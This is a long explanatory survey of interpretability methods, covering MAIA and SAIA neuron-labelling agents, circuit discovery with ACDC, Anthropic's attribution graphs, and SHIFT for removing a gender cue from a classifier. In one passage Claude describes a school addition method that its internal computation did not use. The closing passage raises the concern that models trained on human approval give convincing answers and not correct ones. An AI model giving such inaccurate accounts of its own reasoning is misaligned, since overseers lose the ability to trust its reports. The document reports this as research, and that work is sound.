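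MAIA averaged 0.125, compared with 0.160 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.195 for Linear Explanations. Neither of the other two methods uses an agent, and Linear Explanations here picked one concept from a fixed list. MAIA's labels cost $65 for one set of 100 neurons and $116 for the other, even with a newer and cheaper OpenAI model than the original. The first run produced no description for roughly 10 neurons in the first set and 20 in the second.

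Two of the researchers had developed both of the highest-scoring methods. The test also measured something outside MAIA's instructions, which were to identify the concepts that "maximally activate" a neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute its low score partly to this focus on strong activations and to uneven quality from one neuron to the next. OpenAI's language-model labels also suffered from the focus on strong activations. Running experiments doesn't remove this weakness if their only aim is to find higher activations.

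### The broad shape of a function, without the details

The MIT group had already found a related problem with a text-only predecessor of MAIA. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 small functions that imitate parts of neural networks. An agent could run a function on any input it chose, but could not see the rule the function followed.

One function scored words by their association with road transport. An agent built on GPT-4 tried a few unrelated words, including "car", which scored 0.98. It then tried "bicycle" (0.41), "airplane" (0.001), "bus" (0.98), "train" (0.13) and "boat" (0.0004), and correctly concluded that the function responded to ground vehicles.

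The agent did worse on a numerical function that stays near 9.7, falls steeply for inputs between about 5 and 8, and then stays near 0.7. It found both levels and tested every whole number from −50 to 50 to locate the drop. Its description had the right overall shape but placed the drop between −6 and 0, even though the agent had measured 9.7 at 0 and 8.05 at 5.

The best agent failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately. It often missed small exceptions, as in a function that gives the capital of every country except those in one region. In MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, Rott Shaham attributes these omissions to too little sampling where a function behaves irregularly.

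Agents also tended to start with common words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to spiders. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4 ten starting examples, two of them relevant, and compared three conditions. The percentages show how often an evaluating model, using only the description, picked the right example out of three, so guessing would give 33 per cent.

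| Type of function | Examples only | Experiments only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association with a concept | 89% | 56% | 89% |
| Factual relation, such as country to capital | 74% | 78% | 92% |

Once the agent had good examples to start from, experiments did not help it with concepts, which most resemble the neurons that MAIA labels. MAIA's `dataset_exemplars` tool supplies such examples. Experiments did help with relations, where the agent had to work out a rule and its exceptions.

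### Removing the background from a dog classifier

Rott Shaham and colleagues also used MAIA to correct a classifier. They trained ResNet-18, a small image network, on computer-generated pictures of Labradors, corgis, bulldogs and dachshunds. Each breed usually appeared with a particular background in the training pictures, such as snow or jungle, so the background was a spurious cue. The pairings were different in the test pictures, where the classifier was right 73.1 per cent of the time.

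The last layer before the decision has 512 neurons. The researchers first selected the 50 most informative by fitting a new decision rule with a penalty on the size of its weights, which sets most weights to zero. MAIA then tested each of the 50, often by generating images of all four breeds against several backgrounds. It kept only neurons that responded to a single breed whatever the background, and rejected doubtful cases. The researchers fitted a final decision rule to the remaining 22 neurons, using pictures in which breed and background were still correlated.

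| Neurons used | Pictures used to fit the decision rule | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 (original classifier) | Unbalanced | 73.1% |
| 50 most informative | Unbalanced | 77.9% |
| 22 random ones from the 50 | Unbalanced | 70.5% |
| 22 chosen by the penalty | Unbalanced | 75.7% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | Unbalanced | 83.7% |
| 147 chosen by the penalty | Balanced | 83.0% |
| 22 chosen by the penalty | Balanced | 86.5% |

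MAIA found neurons that depended less on the background. The comparisons with other sets of 22 neurons show that using fewer neurons does not explain the improvement. However, nearly half of the gain over the original classifier came from refitting the decision rule to 50 neurons, before MAIA was involved.

A simpler method did better still. Applying the penalty with just 320 balanced pictures, in which breed and background were unrelated, selected 22 neurons that gave 86.5 per cent. Collecting such pictures requires knowing that the background is the problem, which the researchers did not tell MAIA. Their prompt did help, though, by listing the five kinds of background and telling MAIA to reject neurons that depended on anything other than the dog.

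MAIA could also make its own balanced pictures by prompting Stable Diffusion for a corgi in the snow and then a corgi in the jungle. The training pictures came from an earlier version of the same generator, so MAIA's test images probably resembled them closely. It would be useful to compare MAIA's results with those from fitting the decision rule directly to a balanced set from that generator, without an agent. Photographs from a hospital or a factory would be harder for the generator to imitate.

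The correction changed only the final decision, so the earlier layers still represent the background. The reported accuracies are all for the rearranged pictures, so they don't show whether the new classifier became worse on the original pairings.

### Searching for likely mistakes

In another experiment, MAIA searched for images that ResNet-152 was likely to misclassify. Given the name of an ImageNet class and the classifier's probability for that class, it looked for settings in which the probability fell even though the object was present. For some classes, it found that the classifier gave higher probabilities to one kind of example. For others, such as flagpoles, the probability stayed much the same in every setting. Rott Shaham and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and say it found only broad categories of failure. They did not measure how many of the classifier's real mistakes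 MAIA would have predicted, and they warn that finding no bias does not show that a model is free of it.

Some of MAIA's errors came from its image tools. Stable Diffusion sometimes gave an attribute to the wrong object, and the editing model had trouble with unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase. It handled "replace the bow tie with a plain shirt" better than "remove the bow tie". If the agent doesn't detect a failed edit, it draws a conclusion from an image that lacks the intended change. Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3, a stronger generator, raised the average activation on matching images from 3.56 to 4.64 for ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 for CLIP, but not for DINO.

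MAIA was also prone to confirmation bias. In one case it generated an underwater scene that activated a neuron more strongly than any of the real photographs had. It then stopped and gave a label specific to that scene, without checking whether something more general would work as well. It may have done this partly because it was prompted to revise its hypotheses only when activations were higher than before. The researchers concluded that MAIA still needed human supervision.

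### Later agents

OpenMAIA, which Camuñas and colleagues published in 2025, also gives a multimodal model tools for selecting, generating and editing images. *LINE* (2026) argues that such agents are complex and themselves hard to interpret, and uses a fixed loop instead. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator illustrates it, and the system measures the target model's activations. The language model then proposes the next concept based on all the earlier results.

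The agent's performance also depends on the model that runs it. Oikarinen and colleagues tried three openly available vision-language models in MAIA, but they failed to write working code or lost track of the images. By October 2026, *AnyBottle* (2026) was using a shortened MAIA prompt with models that run on a researcher's own computer to label both neurons and SAE features. Other agents now explain circuits in language models.

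*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, an agent from members of the MIT group that addresses confirmation bias more directly. It is designed to find which visual attributes a model relies on to recognise an object. SAIA investigates much as MAIA does, but then has to test its conclusion. A separate language model writes ten prompts for images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten for images that should score low. All the images contain the object. If the scores differ too little, SAIA studies the exceptions and starts another round. In one case, it first concluded that a model relied on educational settings to recognise teddy bears, but revised this hypothesis after finding that pictures of children playing with the bears scored highest. Most runs ended after two to four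 rounds, and the full ten rounds cost about $3.

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial classifiers with 18 kinds of known reliance. One bird detector, for example, gives a lower score when there is no beach. SAIA's conclusions predicted the classifiers' scores better than the conclusions of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools. This is partly because SAIA revises its conclusions using nearly the same test. But SAIA also beat the best of ten independent MAIA-style runs, chosen by that test, so repeated attempts alone don't explain the result. When GPT-4 compared both agents' conclusions with the true descriptions, it chose SAIA's about 60 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

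Classifiers that relied on two attributes were harder to diagnose. When both attributes had to be present, SAIA identified both in four cases out of five, and the MAIA-style agent did so in none. When either attribute was enough, SAIA succeeded in one case out of five. For a detector that favoured benches that were wooden or on a beach, SAIA reported a preference for traditional park benches in natural settings. An agent that stops at the first adequate explanation will tend to miss the second attribute, and anyone who used its report to correct the classifier would leave the reliance on that attribute in place.

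SAIA handled faulty tools fairly well. When the researchers blanked half of its image prompts, it detected the fault in 80 per cent of affected trials. It had more trouble with detectors that relied on unusual cues, such as a tie detector that favours women. The image generator almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie, and the language model running the agent probably also associated ties with men.

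The researchers also applied SAIA to two widely used models. It found that CLIP relied on classrooms to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector tested for driving, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The researchers then checked these findings on real photographs. YOLOv8's average score for pedestrians was 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without, a far larger gap than on generated images (0.54 with and 0.33 without). CLIP's scores for teachers differed little, at 0.25 with a classroom and 0.23 without.

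The pedestrian result matters because people also cross roads where there is no crosswalk. But in the real photographs, pedestrians on a crosswalk may also be easier to detect for other reasons, for example because they are closer to the camera or less hidden by parked cars. Editing the crosswalk out of the same photographs would test more directly whether the model relies on it. Li and colleagues left it to the models' users to decide which kinds of reliance were harmful, and did not try to correct either model.

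## Tracing the steps from a question to an answer

A label describes one neuron or feature, but an answer usually depends on many components, each using what earlier ones computed. To follow the whole computation, researchers look for a circuit, the components and connections in a model that carry out a given task. The best-known circuit completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced it by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild*, using GPT-2 small, a smaller version of the model whose neurons GPT-4 later labelled.

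### A circuit traced by hand

GPT-2 is a transformer, as are almost all current language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each token separately. An attention layer consists of several heads. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and all earlier ones, and copies information from them in proportion to the weights. A head "attends" to the tokens it gives large weights. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and researchers name a head by its layer and number, such as 9.6.

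Wang and colleagues found that the model's score for the right name was, on average, 3.56 higher than its score for the other name. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model gave the right name the higher score in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 per cent for the same model and task, possibly because there the right name had to score higher than every other token, not just the other name.

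The researchers' main tool was path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. It replaces what one head passes directly to a chosen later part of the model, so it separates the head's direct effect from effects that run through other heads. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names, in which no name occurs twice. Starting at the output, the researchers found the heads that affected it directly, then the heads that affected those, and so on back towards the input. Read forwards, the circuit has three main steps:

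1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position.
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pick up this record and turn the next heads' attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads, also at "to", attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Each step has experimental support. When the researchers passed a range of names through the weights of the three name-mover heads, the same name was among the top five output tokens over 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The first step mainly records a position. Patching in activations from sentences with different names in the same positions made little difference, whereas changing the positions lowered the score sharply.

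The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Two of them make the right answer less likely by lowering the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all the other heads with averages from the three-name sentences. The circuit alone kept 87 per cent of the score difference. It was harder to show that the circuit was complete. When the researchers switched off all three name-mover heads, the score difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. Taken alone, that result would have suggested that the name movers hardly mattered. Eight of these backup heads are among the circuit's 26 heads.

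A complete circuit should also respond as the whole model does when heads are removed. The researchers removed the same heads from both and found similar scores when the heads were chosen at random. But when they searched for the sets that produced the largest gap, they found one of 3.09, nearly as large as the original score difference. So although the circuit can do the task, it doesn't include everything the model can use to do it.

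The researchers also used the circuit to predict a weakness. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. To test this, they inserted a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part where John hands something over, so that both names occurred twice. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the extra length was not the cause. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could have found such sentences without the circuit by trying enough variations. They did not try to correct the model.

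### Automating the search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned the repeated patching into an algorithm called ACDC. The user supplies prompts for the task, comparison prompts that lack the pattern of interest, and a threshold $\tau$. The program treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as heads and MLP layers, and whose edges are the connections between them. It then works backwards from the output:

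1. Take one connection into the current component and replace what it carries with the activation from a comparison prompt.
2. Measure how far the predictions now are from those of the intact model.
3. If this distance has grown by less than $\tau$, leave the connection out for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for every remaining connection, moving towards the input.

If $G$ is the intact model, $H$ the part that remains and $e$ the connection under test, the program removes $e$ when

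$$D(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

An invented example shows the procedure and one of its weaknesses. Heads A and B each copy the right name to the output, and either one is enough. Head C plays almost no part in the task. The threshold is 0.1.

| Connection tested | Distance before | Distance after | Increase | Decision |
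|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to output | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Remove |
| B to output | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.90 | Keep |
| C to output | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Remove |

The program reports a circuit that contains B but not A. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A instead. The circuit works, but if someone disabled B to stop the behaviour, A would still produce it. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order of testing affected their results.

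One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's approximately 32,000 connections. Other researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in the published circuit.

The method was less reliable elsewhere. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, it tended to miss heads that work against the right answer. If the measure is the score difference between the names, removing such a head improves the result, so the program discards it. Results also depended heavily on which replacement activations were used. On two tiny models built to run a known algorithm, ACDC did poorly with activations from comparison prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

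For the language-model tasks, Conmy and colleagues could compare their results only with circuits that people had found. Those circuits probably include some unnecessary connections and lack some important ones.

ACDC also needs at least one run of the model for every connection it tests. Attribution patching, which the researcher Neel Nanda described in 2023, replaces those runs with an estimate from the gradient, the slope of the output measure $m$ with respect to an activation $a$:

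$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a'$ is the activation from the comparison prompt. If patching would change an activation from 2 to 5 and the slope is 0.3, the estimated effect is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. Estimating the effects for all the connections takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that also produces gradients in training. In 2023 Syed, Rager and Conmy reported that this method outperformed ACDC.

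The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same over the whole change, so it can be badly wrong where the model's response is curved. It also can't use ACDC's measure, the distance from the intact model, because that distance is at its minimum of zero before anything changes, which makes the slope zero for every connection. Researchers instead use something like the score difference between the names.

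### Graphs built from features

ACDC finds the components, but people still have to work out what each one does. That is difficult for attention heads because the same head can have unrelated roles on different texts. Features are finer units, and researchers had already used circuits made of SAE features to correct a classifier. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method, developed at Anthropic, that shows which features influenced which others on a single prompt.

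An SAE describes the activations at one place in the model. It doesn't show how they lead to the next layer's features, because the MLP layer in between applies a nonlinear function. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a transcoder, a network that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input by way of a few active features. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer $\ell$ is

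$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^{k}$$

where $a^k$ lists the strengths of the features at layer $k$, and the weights $W^{k \to \ell}$ convert them into contributions to layer $\ell$. As with an SAE, training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

Substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement produced the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. The researchers tested only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excludes the easiest cases.

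A replacement model that matches the original half the time is not enough to explain a particular answer, so the researchers adjust it for each prompt. They correct the transcoder's errors by adding fixed terms called error nodes, and they freeze the attention weights at their values in the original model. The adjusted model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the adjustments guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

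With these parts fixed, the influence of one active feature on another is a simple product. An edge from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight that links the two. All the edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature is active if that total exceeds its threshold. The resulting diagram is an attribution graph. It can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so a program prunes it. The standard settings remove about nine nodes in ten and lose 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes usually remain, and people sort them into groups with related meanings.

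### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small production model at the time, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might reach this answer by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the Texan capital, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

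The graph contained both routes. In one, features for Dallas fed features for Texas, and the Texas features, together with features that promote the name of a capital, fed features that promote the word "Austin". The other ran directly from Dallas to Austin. The invented numbers below show how the inputs in such a graph add up for a "say Austin" feature with a threshold of 3.

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
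|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Say a capital | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Dallas, directly | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Error nodes | – | – | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 4.5 |

Without the Texas feature, the total would be 2.5 and "say Austin" would be inactive.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the real graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave completions that were not capitals. They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

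The swap is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for the state, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". A simpler experiment would have copied all the activations at one layer from the Oakland prompt, without a transcoder. The model would probably also have answered "Sacramento", but the copy would have included everything that differed between the prompts, so the experiment could not have shown that the state was the part that mattered.

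Studying a single prompt reveals little about how general a mechanism is. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude writes rhyming couplets across multiple poems. Before Claude wrote the second line, features for possible final words, such as "rabbit", were sometimes already active. When the researchers activated such features for a chosen word in 25 randomly selected poems, the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model does not always plan.

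### An explanation of a sum the model did differently

The same model correctly added 36 and 59. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The attribution graph instead showed one set of features estimating the size of the sum, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". Another set handled the last digit, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to "ends in 5". The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The graph had the same features whether or not the request for an explanation followed.

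The explanation describes a correct way to add, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed a fault in it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and that training on the answers separately produced a method of adding that no text describes.

An experiment with a list of references confirmed that the last-digit feature also plays a role in text that does not look like arithmetic. The model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. The feature for last digits 6 and 9 was active here too, and replacing it with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

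### What the graphs leave out

The method gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. Even the graphs for those cases contain error nodes, which nobody can interpret. These nodes stand for computation that the transcoder failed to reproduce.

Because the attention weights are frozen, a graph also can't explain why a head attended to a token, only what information it moved from there. In the indirect-object circuit, directing attention is the central step. A graph of that sentence could show "Mary" reaching the output, but it would leave out how the S-inhibition heads turn attention away from "John". Lindsey and colleagues met the same problem when Claude had to give the opposite of "small". The graph did not show a crucial interaction that seemed to work by changing where heads attended.

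Because of these gaps, a developer who finds nothing suspicious in a graph should treat that as only weak evidence that the model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss computation important to safety.

Another problem is that the graph describes the replacement model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that developers judge a transcoder by whether its outputs match the original's, and that two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Treating the graph as an account of the original model therefore assumes that the mechanisms match too.

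A cross-layer transcoder could produce a graph that omits a step the original model takes. Suppose the model computes Texas from Dallas in an early layer, then Austin from Texas in a later one. An early transcoder feature for this prompt could write both results itself, because it contributes to all later layers. The sparsity penalty may favour this, since it takes one active feature instead of two. The graph does include the Texas step, which is reassuring. The direct edges from Dallas to Austin are harder to interpret, since they might reflect a shortcut in the original model or only one in the transcoder.

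Interventions reduce the uncertainty. In the Sacramento experiment, the original model produced the answer, and it could have responded differently from what the graph predicted. Šekrst and Geld accept this kind of test as the best available standard, but note that the features the researchers swapped still came from the transcoder. Some of the checks on other features are weaker than they look, because Anthropic's intervention technique holds part of the model at the values the graph implies. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

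Other groups have since rebuilt the method. Neuronpedia describes an open library, Circuit Tracer, that works with small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes another outside implementation. Anthropic has also used attribution graphs to check a newer tool that describes activations in ordinary English. Each graph still takes a person considerable time to interpret.

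### An agent explains the parts of known circuits

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could do some of this interpretive work. They used circuits of attention heads and MLP layers that other researchers had already found and explained. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, had to work out what each component did, and the team compared its explanations with the published ones.

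The smallest of the six circuits had eight heads and predicted the last letter of an acronym in GPT-2 small. The largest had 64 heads and tracked which object was in which box in LLaMA-7B. Two were indirect-object circuits, and one of these was the GPT-2 circuit without its backup heads.

For each component, the agent received 20 prompts from the task and some initial measurements on ten of them. It could look up which tokens a head attended to, run activation patching, or use the logit lens, which converts a component's output into scores for possible next tokens. In each round it interpreted the latest results, proposed several hypotheses and chose experiments to tell them apart. Once it settled on an explanation, it wrote a short description. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions, and GPT-5 judged which published explanation each description matched best.

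The agent's experiments were often sensible. While studying name-mover head 9.9, it tried verbs other than "gave", added a third person, and replaced the people with a company and its client. It concluded that the head finds the person who is not acting and promotes that person's name. But according to Wang and colleagues, the name movers copy whichever name they attend to, and the S-inhibition heads determine which name that is. The agent attributed the S-inhibition heads' role to head 9.9, an easy mistake when it studies each component separately.

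Across the study, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds for each component. Haklay and colleagues compared it with a much simpler method. They ran all the tools on ten prompts, using randomly chosen comparison prompts for the patching, and gave Claude the results to interpret in a single pass. The simpler method did about as well as the agent, but neither consistently matched the experts.

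This result resembles one from FIND, where experiments did not help an agent describe concepts when it started with good examples. Here too, the agent may have learned most of what it needed from the initial measurements. But this comparison was flawed, so it is hard to tell what the experiments contributed.

### Wrong answers and remembered ones

The published explanations were not always reliable. One study had described head 2.6 of Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 general texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. The head might still behave as described on the indirect-object sentences, which were not among these texts. But an agent that reported the inconsistency would have lost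 marks for doing so.

They found similar discrepancies in the box-tracking circuit. According to its published account, 40 of the heads fetch the correct object. On 500 examples, some of these heads often attended most to something else, or lowered the correct object's probability.

Claude may also have memorised some of the answers. When the team asked it about the GPT-2 indirect-object circuit without providing measurements or web access, it listed the heads by layer and number and described their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. During the experiments, Claude had given no sign of recognising the task and mostly had not used the published terms. It did not recall the box-tracking study, but it guessed a broadly similar mechanism from a single example prompt.

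To find out whether Claude was using the measurements at all, the team mixed them with randomly rearranged copies:

$$(1 - \alpha) \times \text{original} + \alpha \times \text{rearranged}$$

Accuracy on the GPT-2 indirect-object circuit changed little up to $\alpha = 0.7$, then fell substantially for both the agent and the single-pass method. Both therefore depended on the measurements to some extent.

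The flat part of the curve could reflect memory, but it could also mean that the partly rearranged weights still show the pattern. Suppose a head gives "Mary" a weight of 0.8, and rearranging moves that weight to a random token. At $\alpha = 0.5$, "Mary" and the random token each get about 0.4. The random token changes from prompt to prompt, but the correct name gets about 0.4 every time, so Claude could still detect the pattern across ten prompts. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the correct name gets only about 0.08.

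### Testing explanations by swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. The team made two exchanges for each pair of heads, one of the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) and one of the weights that determine what it copies (OV). They measured how far each exchange moved the model's predictions on 40 prompts and averaged the two results:

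$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which OpenAI had used to test neuron labels. Heads in the same group should be close together by this measure, and heads in different groups far apart. The silhouette score, a standard statistic, checks this for each head:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is the head's average distance to the rest of its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. A head with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.4$ scores 0.75. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives average scores for five of the circuits.

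| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups were better than random ones but usually worse than the experts'. Again, the agent had no consistent advantage over a single pass. Results varied considerably between runs, so the test is useful for choosing the best of several groupings. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the published ones, but in Pythia-160M there was almost no relationship.

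Even the published groups scored at most 0.21, far from a clean separation. The experts may have grouped some heads wrongly, or heads with the same role may not be fully interchangeable. The test also doesn't measure whether the descriptions are correct, so an agent could group the three name movers together, call them punctuation heads and get the same score. Because the distance depends on changes in the output, two heads that barely affect the task will seem alike even if they do quite different things.

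## Removing a gender cue from an occupation classifier

Developers can also use a circuit to find what to remove from a model. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE features and used one circuit to stop a classifier of biographies from relying on gender.

The biographies came from Bias in Bios, a collection that labels each person's profession and gender. The researchers trained the classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so it could classify every training example correctly by using gender, a spurious cue, instead of profession.

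To find out which of the two the classifier had learned, the researchers tested it on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier that used only profession would match the profession labels in this set 100 per cent of the time and the gender labels 50 per cent of the time. The actual classifier matched profession 61.9 per cent of the time and gender 87.4 per cent. Because the four groups are the same size, it follows from these figures that the classifier gave the correct profession for about 99 per cent of the male professors and female nurses, but only about 25 per cent of the female professors and male nurses.

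### Finding the features behind the decision

The classifier had two parts. Pythia-70M, a small open language model, read the biography, and a simple linear rule turned its activations, averaged over all the tokens, into a decision. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations at each layer of Pythia. They then measured how much each feature contributed to the classifier's success on the biased training data. The effect of feature $i$ on a biography $x$ is

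$$\text{effect}_i = m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\log C(y \mid x)$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's strength and $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The quantity $m$ is large when the classifier is wrong, so a positive effect means that the feature was helping.

Instead of ablating every feature in turn, the researchers used a more accurate version of attribution patching, which averages the slope at $N = 10$ points between zero and the feature's actual strength:

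$$\text{effect}_i \approx -f_i \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\right|_{\frac{k}{N} f_i}$$

An invented example shows why the extra points matter. Suppose a feature for "she" has a strength of 4 in a nurse's biography, and the classifier gives "nurse" a probability of 95 per cent. Without the feature, the probability would be 27 per cent.

| Method | Effect of the "she" feature |
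|---|---|
| Ablating it | 1.26 |
| Estimate from one slope | 0.19 |
| Estimate from ten slopes | 1.40 |

When the classifier is already confident, a small change in the feature hardly affects $m$, so the single slope misses most of the effect.

Marks and colleagues had first tried the method on sentences in which Pythia had to choose a singular or plural verb. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The error terms are the part of the activations that the SAEs failed to reconstruct, between 1 and 15 per cent of the variation. Removing the error terms from the main path between layers severely disrupted the model.

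### Judging, ablating and retraining

For the biography classifier, 67 features had effects above the chosen threshold. The researchers inspected each one by hand, looking at the texts in a general collection that activated it most and the words whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. One feature was active on female-related words in women's biographies and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for removal. They kept another that was active on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the profession.

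They set those 55 features to zero and left the rest of the model unchanged. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear rule on the same biased biographies. This retraining wouldn't help the original model, because the rule would learn to use gender again. After the features are set to zero, most of the information about gender is gone, so the rule has to fit the labels with what remains, mainly information about the profession.

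| Classifier | Profession | Gender (ideal: 50%) | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
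| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The whole procedure is called SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). With retraining, it did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. The concept bottleneck, an older approach, gives the classifier only a measure of how closely a biography matches 20 chosen keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure".

Using human judgement to choose which features to remove worked at least as well as using the balanced labels. Profession accuracy was the same, and accuracy for the worst-performing group was higher.

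By the same arithmetic as before, accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from about 99 to 95 per cent after SHIFT with retraining. The original 99 per cent probably depended on the gender cue, because the classifier trained on balanced data got only about 92 per cent of those groups right.

### What SHIFT needs instead of balanced data

Ordinary retraining needs examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer, such as male nurses and female professors. A developer who has such examples can train on them, as with MIT's dog classifier, where training on 320 balanced pictures worked better than the agent. SHIFT is meant for cases where such examples are unavailable. Marks and colleagues have in mind models that learn from human approval. If people approve of any answer that looks right to them, developers cannot use the training data to distinguish a model that gives correct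 answers from one that gives convincing ones.

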